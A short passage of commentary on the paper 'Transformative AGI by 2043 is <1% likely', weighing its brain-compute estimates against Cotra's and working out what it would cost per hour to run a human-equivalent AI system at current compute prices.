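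"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" assigns its lowest probability, 16%, to the condition that running a human-equivalent system will cost less than $25 an hour. The paper estimates that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least a hundred thousand times Cotra's estimate of 10^15. At the 10^18 FLOP per dollar achieved in training Grok 4, running a system at 10^20 FLOP/s would cost $360,000 an hour, and running one at 10^15 FLOP/s would cost $3.60.

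If Cotra's figure for worms were too low by the same factor of 10^5, the evolution anchor would rise to 10^46 FLOP. At the current growth rate of effective compute, this would delay the date by only about five years. The disagreement matters much more for the cost of running AI, which a bound on training compute does not limit. Most of the other conditions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list, such as building robots and avoiding wars, could also delay transformative AI after there is enough compute to train it.
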